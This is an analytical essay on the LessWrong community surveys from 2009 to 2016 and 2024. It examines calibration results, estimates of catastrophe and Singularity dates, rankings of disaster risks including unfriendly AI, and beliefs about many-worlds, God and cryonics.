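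Another reader used a biased coin to show what was wrong with judging the 2014 questions separately. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and someone who knows this predicts heads on each of 100 tosses with 80% confidence. About 80 predictions will be right, so the guesser is perfectly calibrated. Now sort the tosses by result:

| Tosses | Number | Stated confidence | Predictions right | Apparent verdict |
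|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ("easy") | 80 | 80% | 100% | Underconfident |
| Tails ("hard") | 20 | 80% | 0% | Overconfident |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80% | Perfectly calibrated |

Calling a survey question easy because most people got it right has a similar effect. Some questions count as easy only because the popular guess happened to be correct. Even well-calibrated people would therefore show underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones.

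Telling an easy toss from a hard one is a different skill from calibration, though a critic replied that the guesser's inability to do so in the example was a failure of calibration. If a red coin lands heads 80% of the time and a blue one 70%, and they are tossed equally often, a guesser who says 80% for red and 70% for blue knows more about the coins than one who always says 75%. The two are equally well calibrated, because both are right as often as they expect.

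The critic had a better point about Alexander's method. Alexander had grouped answers by confidence rather than by whether they were right, as a test of calibration should. But grouping does not solve the problem within a single question, because people in every group face the same fact and may have been misled by the same thing.

Even a sound measurement of miscalibration would not prove that people had reasoned badly, because people can weigh misleading evidence sensibly and still be wrong more often than they expect. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* calls the step from "miscalibrated" to "irrational" a substantive inference that needs its own defence. But part of Alexander's complaint still holds. Someone who claims to be certain should almost never be wrong, on any question, and many respondents who claimed certainty were wrong.

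### Ten questions taken together

The ten questions in 2014 covered the largest bone in the body, Barack Obama's birth state, the battle of Trafalgar, the Norse All-Father, a Nobel Prize, the densest planet, the husband of Rachel and Leah, the "powerhouse of the cell", the fourth most populous country and the best-selling computer game. The Nobel question was faulty because it asked who won the 1936 prize for work in quantum physics and gave the answer as Werner Heisenberg, whose prize was for 1932.

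The answers were messy as well. A reader scored everyone with a logarithmic rule, which penalises people heavily for giving a low probability to something true. The worst score went to someone who got nine of the ten answers right but had apparently written 1 or 0.99 to mean near-certainty on a form that asked for percentages, and so was scored as about 1% sure. Another respondent typed probabilities into the answer boxes, so "100" was recorded as a confident answer to the question of which coast Trafalgar was fought off. Alexander also marked misspellings such as "Mitocondria" as confident wrong answers. Errors like these add noise to individual scores, which may be why he found no correlations in his own search.

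Unnamed first cleaned the data, keeping the 1,141 people who had filled in all ten pairs of boxes in a sensible format and accepting answers such as "femer", "Hawii" and "Wotan", the German name for Odin. Accepting misspellings added 97 correct answers on the mitochondria question alone. Unnamed then added up each person's ten probabilities to get the number of correct answers that person should expect. On average, respondents expected 4.79 correct answers and got 4.40, a gap of 0.39, or about four percentage points per question. With the original marking, the gap would have been 0.54.

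The individual questions varied much more than the average:

| Question | Mean confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densest planet | 35% | 18% | +17 points |
| Best-selling computer game | 22% | 7% | +15 points |
| Obama's birth state | 71% | 82% | −11 points |
| Norse All-Father | 75% | 87% | −12 points |

With swings this large, a different set of ten questions could easily have doubled the overall gap or removed it. Respondents were probably a little overconfident. Unnamed thought the gap was smaller than research on overconfidence usually finds, but had no published figures at hand to compare it with.

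People can be poorly calibrated even when the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy is small. Someone who gives every answer a 40% chance and gets 40% right has no gap, but has shown no ability to tell good guesses from bad ones. Unnamed therefore also plotted all 11,410 answers, with confidence on one axis and right or wrong on the other, and fitted a straight line. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1. The slope was 0.91, so when people were ten points more confident, they were on average about nine points more likely to be right. This was better than Alexander's graphs for single questions had suggested.

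The critic of the coin example objected that a straight line is unsuitable for answers that can only be right or wrong, and that Unnamed should have used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Unnamed replied that perfect calibration is a straight line, so it is natural to measure the slope, and posted a conventional graph of accuracy at eleven levels of confidence. This is a fair defence of the estimate, but it does not provide a margin of error, and Unnamed had not tested whether the differences between groups' slopes were larger than chance would produce.

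### Training or selection?

Unnamed's analysis also contradicts Alexander's claim that veterans did no better than newcomers:

| Group | People | Expected right | Actually right | Gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Active in person | 171 | 4.55 | 4.29 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
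| High test scores | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| At least 1,000 karma | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

These comparisons are more reliable than the overall gap because every group answered the same questions. But more involved respondents were only slightly less overconfident. Unnamed combined nine signs of involvement, such as karma, meetups and reading the Sequences, into one scale. The scale's correlation with overconfidence was −0.085, which is unlikely to be due to chance but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence.

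Self-reported test scores correlated with overconfidence about twice as strongly, at −0.16 to −0.19. This suggests that selection explains at least some of the difference, because the site may have kept people who were already good at such questions. The earlier surveys give mixed evidence on how much of it test scores could explain. In 2011 people with stronger ties to LessWrong reported higher IQs, but in 2012 those with at least 1,000 karma reported about the same scores as everyone else.

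The CFAR alumni are the best evidence for training. They knew slightly less than the average respondent but expected to know a good deal less, so their gap was small because they were less confident. People with high karma or high test scores knew more than average and expected to. A calibration course ought to lower confidence, and CFAR had developed its own games for practising calibration. *[LINK] How to calibrate your confidence intervals* reports a claim by Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, that half a day of training makes 90% of people almost perfectly calibrated. In one of his exercises, people choose between betting $1,000 that the truth lies in their 90% range and betting it on a spinner that wins 90% of the time. Anyone who prefers the spinner has made the range too narrow.

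Still, there were only 91 alumni, and their advantage of about a quarter of a question over everyone else could be chance. They had also chosen to attend a workshop on reasoning, so they may have been unusually cautious already. Unnamed, who did the analysis, also had a stake in the result, having signed another study of the surveys "Dan from CFAR".

A separate study by Unnamed adds some support. CFAR had put five questions on the 2012 survey, adapted from psychological research on biases and reasoning errors. On all four that could be compared with published studies, respondents showed less bias than the people in those studies, and Unnamed again found less bias among those closer to the community. One commenter suspected that devoted readers had just spent more time on the survey, which was untimed. Another checked this for the first question, using the number of blanks people left elsewhere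 on the form as a measure of effort. Those who had answered it correctly left 16.7 blanks on average, against 17.7 for the others, which was not a significant difference.

So effort probably isn't the main explanation, but the study, like the calibration data, compares different people at one time. Detecting an effect of training would require testing the same people before and after. Readers of the Sequences may also have recognised the type of problem, which would help them more on a questionnaire than in daily life. The two studies are good evidence that committed members did slightly better, but weak evidence that LessWrong had made them better. Some readers doubted that it could have. One wrote that better habits take long hours of practice and can't come from reading a website. Another suspected that most people came for the company and the pleasure of new ideas.

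### The 2016 questions

For the 2016 survey, ingres wrote new calibration questions. Each was supposed to be answerable, at least roughly, with primary school science and some estimation. The questions were also meant to get progressively harder and to test whether people understood basic probability, for example whether they gave a suitably high probability to a statement of the form "A or B".

The questions first appeared without margins of error. After the survey opened, Alexander pointed out that people asked for the size of a football had to guess whether their answer was right to the exact centimetre. ingres first replied that the software didn't allow changes while the survey was running, but then found a way to add ranges on the evening of 25 March, the day after it opened. People who had already answered had faced a harder test, and ingres promised to allow for that in the analysis.

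The organiser, ingres, spent many hours trying to get the answers into a readable format for the calibration analysis, which delayed this part of the results. ingres then gave up and thanked another user, Houshalter, for doing a separate analysis. The organiser's write-up therefore has no calibration figures to compare with those of earlier years. To check whether people were following instructions, the survey also asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads, and the write-up reports an average answer of 49.8%.

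ingres admitted to having put less effort into the calibration and probability sections than into any others, and planned to rebuild them for the next survey. The new version was to include advice on making predictions and forecasting questions in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which respondents would have had to answer before anybody knew the outcome. The next survey was the one that collapsed in 2017.

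## What did respondents expect of catastrophe and the Singularity?

Every survey from 2009 to 2016 asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. The median answer was 80% each time:

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.1% | 67.6% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| Median | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
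| Middle half of answers | – | 50–90% | 55–90% | 60–95% | 55–90% | – |

The median respondent therefore put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at one in five. Respondents who claimed certainty about factual questions were often wrong, so these figures are better evidence of what the community believed than of the actual risk.

The median stayed steady partly because respondents favoured round numbers. In 2016, 80% was the most common answer, and when many people give the same number, opinion can shift considerably without changing the median. The mean did change, but its two largest changes may have little to do with respondents' outlook. Some people typed decimals in 2011, which may have lowered that year's mean, since 0.7 entered for 70% counts as less than 1%. If one person in twenty did this and nobody corrected it, a true mean of 71.1%, the same as in 2012, would appear as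 67.6%. That proportion is plausible, because a reader analysing the 930 public responses found only 822 with at least one probability answer and no decimals. The mean's four-point rise between 2014 and 2016 is too large to be chance, but it coincided with the recruitment of many people from outside the forum.

A reader also noticed in 2011 that the question was tagged "p(xrisk)", although it asked for the chance of avoiding disaster, and worried that people in a hurry would give the chance of disaster instead. Anyone who typed 20 when they meant 80 would have lowered the mean.

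Alexander and ingres both called these disasters existential risks, but the death of 90% of people is not the same as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In 2012, a disaster that killed 90% of people would have left about 700 million alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-18th century. A reader of that year's results pointed out that humanity could lose 95% of its members, recover and go on to colonise the galaxy. Another disaster might kill only 5% but prevent people from ever settling space. The survey would count only the first as a catastrophe, although only the second would be existential by Bostrom's definition. The survival question therefore doesn't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was.

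### Dates for the Singularity

The surveys also asked when the Singularity would come, meaning the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2067 | 2080 | 2090 | 2090 | 2080 |
| Middle half of answers | – | 2050–2150 | 2060–2150 | 2060–2150 | – |
| Years from survey to median | 58 | 69 | 77 | 76 | 64 |

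The 2012 write-up gives no date for the Singularity, and it isn't clear whether Alexander left out the question or only the answers. Only the medians are usable, because a few extreme answers distort the means. In 2009 one person's answer of 100,000 AD raised the mean to 9,899, and in 2013 several people filled the box with nines. The mean in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* is about 81 quadrillion, apparently because one respondent entered a 1 followed by twenty zeros.

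In 2011 Alexander asked respondents for a year that the Singularity was equally likely to fall before or after, and told them to leave the box blank if they thought it would never happen. One respondent, who put the overall chance of a Singularity at just under 50%, objected that no year fitted and that a blank would suggest far more certainty than they had. By 2016 the question asked for a year with even odds "conditional on the Singularity occurring".

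The same beliefs can lead to different dates under the two wordings. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the Singularity ever happens. Under the old wording, they should name the year by which its probability reaches 50%. Under the new wording, they should name the year by which it reaches 30%, half of 60%, which comes sooner. If the 2014 form still used the old wording, this change alone could explain why the median moved from 2090 to 2080.

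All the medians also exclude people who gave no date. In 2014, 1,394 people answered the survival question and 1,177 gave a Singularity year. If the other 217 all meant "never", the median for the whole group would fall between 2090 and 2150.

Another worry was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. On the 2011 form, the survival question mentioned 2100 and came before the Singularity question. One respondent read a warning about this, tried to think of other years, and still ended up with 2100. Alexander changed the order after 104 responses. He reported in *2011 Survey Results* that a t-test, which compares means, found no significant difference between responses before and after the change, and that the trend was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would produce. But he had also called the mean useless because some answers were absurdly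 high. Unless he removed those first, the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

ingres added a question in 2016 about when most people in the respondent's country would struggle to find work because of automation. The median was 2050, thirty years before the median Singularity. Most respondents looked forward to the end of work, with 81% calling it a good thing. Asked to pick their two biggest worries about it, 1,066 people chose the rich keeping everything for themselves, and 416 chose machines that no longer needed humans and let them starve or disposed of them.

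### The likeliest disaster

Respondents also chose the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. These are the shares among people who picked one of the eight listed:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Nuclear war | 15.3% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 21.1% |
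| Environmental collapse | 14.7% | 15.7% | 16.6% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 13.6% | 12.6% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Natural pandemic | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Asteroid strike | 4.7% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| People choosing a listed disaster | 985 | 1,086 | 1,510 | 1,386 | 1,542 |

Respondents chose an engineered pandemic most often every year. The published figures for unfriendly AI, the surveys' name for a powerful AI with goals harmful to humanity, ranged from 13.5% to 17.2%. Calculated on the same base, the share choosing AI was 17.6% in both 2014 (244 of 1,386 people) and 2016 (271 of 1,542). ingres reported a one-point rise between those years, but this was another comparison of percentages with different bases.

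The correction reduces the rise for nuclear war from 4.8 points to 3.9. ingres wondered whether new respondents or world politics had caused the rise. New respondents can't fully explain it, since the share had already grown by more than three points between 2013 and 2014, before the wider recruitment. Russia annexed Crimea between those two surveys, which may have made nuclear war seem more likely, but nobody asked respondents for their reasons.

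These shares rank the dangers but don't give a probability for any of them. Someone who chose AI as the most likely danger might have put its chance of killing nearly everyone at 15% or at 1%.

In 2012 almost a third of respondents chose one of the two kinds of pandemic as the most likely catastrophe, about twice as many as chose any other disaster. A reader was surprised and wondered whether the community was discussing the wrong risks. In 2021 a forum user asked why LessWrong had not discussed in 2013 and 2014 gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Someone who thought a pandemic more likely could still reasonably work on AI, because survivors of a pandemic that killed 90% of people might rebuild, while a hostile AI might leave no survivors. That would justify giving AI more attention, but hardly justifies neglecting the danger that respondents ranked first.

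### What committed members believed

The reader who analyzed the 822 responses combined karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community into one measure of commitment. More committed members expected an earlier Singularity and were more willing to name a date. They also gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe and more often chose unfriendly AI as the most likely cause. The comment reports that each effect was unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't give the sizes of the effects.

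Unlike the link between commitment and libertarian politics, these patterns remained when the reader left out time in the community and measured commitment only by karma and reading of the Sequences. So longer-standing members having arrived with different views can't be the whole explanation. The patterns are equally consistent with the forum persuading its readers, many of whom had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, and with people who already worried about AI reading more of a site where others shared their worry.

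In *2014 Survey Results*, respondents rated the mission of MIRI, the AI risk research group, more highly than its effectiveness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mission averaged 3.90 and effectiveness 3.23. The median for effectiveness was 3, the middle of the scale, which may mean that many people thought MIRI was mediocre or that they had no idea how well it was doing.

Alexander's 2013 and 2014 analyses seem to contradict the link between commitment and fear of catastrophe. In 2014 he described a group of beliefs encouraged by the Sequences that tended to go together, including support for MIRI's mission. "Weirdly", he wrote, belief in global catastrophic risk correlated negatively with most of them. He had said much the same in 2013.

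He most likely read the column backwards. It was labelled "P Global Catastrophic Risk", but its mean was about 72% and its median 80%, like the survival answers in other years. In 2012 he had labelled the same item "No catastrophic risk". If the column recorded the chance of catastrophe, the community's average estimate would have risen from 29% in 2012 to 73% in 2013 and fallen to 24% by 2016. A later organiser's list of questions also shows the survival question under the heading "P(Global catastrophic risk)".

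The 2014 correlation of −0.174 with MIRI's mission actually means that people who approved of the mission thought humanity *less* likely to survive. People who gave more to MIRI and CFAR were also more pessimistic (−0.132), as were those who thought someone now alive would reach the age of 1,000 (−0.132). The correlations are small, with the largest accounting for about 3% of the variation, but they are not weird, and they agree with the 2011 analysis.

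Alexander seems to have made a similar mistake in 2011. He reported that people who saw high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and that he had found the same in 2009. In 2009 he had found the opposite, that people who thought aliens likely were more confident that humanity would survive. The 2014 data show the same pattern as 2009, with a correlation of 0.122.

People explained both versions with the Great Filter, the idea that some obstacle stops most life from spreading through space. Alexander suggested in 2009 that if we seem to be alone, something may have killed off everyone else. A reader argued in 2011 that if aliens exist but have not colonised other stars, the obstacle probably still lies ahead of us. Because the Great Filter can account for either result, it is not much help in checking which one is right.

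### How other beliefs changed

The surveys repeated several other probability questions. The table gives the mean answer, with the median in brackets, in per cent:

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds theory is roughly right | 55.7 (65) | 56.5 (65) | 51.6 (55) | 50.0 (50) | 47.6 (50) | 44.6 (50) |
| Humans are causing significant global warming | 69.4 (80) | 70.7 (85) | 79.1 (90) | 80.7 (90) | 81.7 (90) | 83.3 (90) |
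| God exists | 4.2 (0) | 5.6 (0) | 6.0 (0) | 9.1 (0.01) | 8.3 (0.01) | 15.5 (1) |
| We live in a simulation | 16.9 (5) | 19.0 (5) | 25.1 (10) | 24.1 (10) | 24.3 (10) | 25.3 (10) |
| Someone now alive will reach 1,000 | 29.2 (20) | 23.6 (10) | 25.1 (10) | 27.6 (10) | 24.6 (10) | 25.3 (10) |
| A person frozen today will be revived | 22.3 (10) | 21.1 (10) | 18.5 (8) | 22.8 (10) | 22.3 (10) | 21.2 (10) |

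The many-worlds theory holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky had argued for it in the Sequences, and in the 2009, 2011 and 2012 surveys, people who had been members longer believed it more strongly. New readers who had not absorbed his argument could therefore have lowered the average without anyone changing their mind. Knowledge of physics seems to have mattered less. In 2012, people who could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gave the theory an average probability of 54.3%, compared with 51.3% among those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

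Belief in human-caused warming rose most between 2011 and 2012. Answers entered as decimals may have lowered the 2011 mean here too, but the 2012 sample also had fewer doubters, since the median rose and the 25th percentile went from 55% to 75%.

The mean probability that respondents gave for God's existence rose while the median stayed at 1% or less, so the typical respondent remained almost certain that there is no God. A few believers can raise the mean considerably, and theists grew from 3.6% of respondents in 2011 to 6.9% in 2014, enough to account for the rise over those years.

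Much of the jump in 2016 is probably an error. ingres published both the sum and the mean of the answers, and dividing the sum by the mean gives the number of people counted. The question about aliens in the universe had 1,439 answers, but the one about God had only 1,002 and the one about revealed religion 807. In 2014 all three got between 1,376 and 1,393. The answers are missing from questions that many people had always answered with 0, so ingres's program probably treated zeros as blanks. Restoring them lowers the mean for God to about 11% and the mean for religion from 10.6% to about 6%, much closer to the 2014 means of 8% and 5%.

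The median probability respondents gave for living to 1,000 was usually 10% and the mean about 25%, so high hopes belonged mainly to a minority. In 2011, men were much more hopeful than women, at 24.7% against 9.2%. Some of the variation in answers may come from that year's wording, "any person living at this moment". One reader couldn't tell whether this meant at least one person or a person picked at random.

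### The cryonics puzzle

Cryonics is freezing dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In 2011 committed members were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it, but they gave it a lower chance of working. A reader suggested possible reasons, including chance, higher incomes, less procrastination and a greater willingness to bet on long shots.

Chance deserves more weight than it got at the time. Longer-standing members had been more confident in cryonics in 2009, and in 2012 Alexander found no effect either way. The question's wording may also have contributed. One respondent complained in 2011 that their estimate was very low only because they thought humanity unlikely to survive. Committed members were more worried about catastrophe, so if they reasoned the same way, they would have given lower figures without having less confidence in the technology.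 By 2014 the question told people to assume that no global catastrophe destroyed civilisation first. The wording is an incomplete explanation, though, because it should have produced more very low answers among committed members. The reader who had measured commitment found fewer answers above 50% but no change in the number below 10%.

The theory that people sign up for cryonics as a long shot has better support in the 2016 data. Of the 48 people who had signed up, only 14 answered "yes" when asked whether cryonics as practised would work. Most of them evidently regarded it as a gamble, and a modest chance of a very long life can be worth the price to someone who can afford it. Across the whole sample, 49% thought cryonics was possible in principle, but only 7% expected current methods to work.

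In 2014, respondents over 26 gave cryonics a median 7% chance of working, and those under 26 gave it 12%, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. The age difference doesn't solve the puzzle, because committed members in 2011 were no older than the rest. When LessWrong's 2024 survey asked the question again, the answers had hardly changed, with a mean of 21.7% and a median still at 10%.

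### The same questions in 2024

Other expectations had changed a great deal by 2024:

| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe until 2100, mean (median) | 76.3% (80%) | 61.3% (70%) |
| Median year of the Singularity | 2080 | 2040 |
| Someone now alive will reach 1,000, mean (median) | 25.3% (10%) | 37.1% (25%) |
| Many-worlds theory is roughly right, mean (median) | 44.6% (50%) | 48.5% (50%) |
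| Humans are causing significant global warming, mean (median) | 83.3% (90%) | 88.5% (95%) |

The first 2024 figure depends on how one reads the label. The results list "Global catastrophic risk, fixed" with a mean of 38.7% and a median of 30%. "Fixed" suggests that the organiser had changed the question from the chance of survival to the chance of catastrophe, to match its name, so the table subtracts both numbers from 100. If the question still asked about survival, respondents had become much more pessimistic than the table shows.

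Only 279 people took the 2024 survey, and they were more committed than earlier samples: 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, compared with 29% in 2014. Committed members already expected an earlier Singularity and more danger than others did in 2011, so the difference in samples probably exaggerates the change, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Among people who gave a date, the share expecting the Singularity by 2060 rose from about a quarter in 2014 to about three-quarters in 2024.
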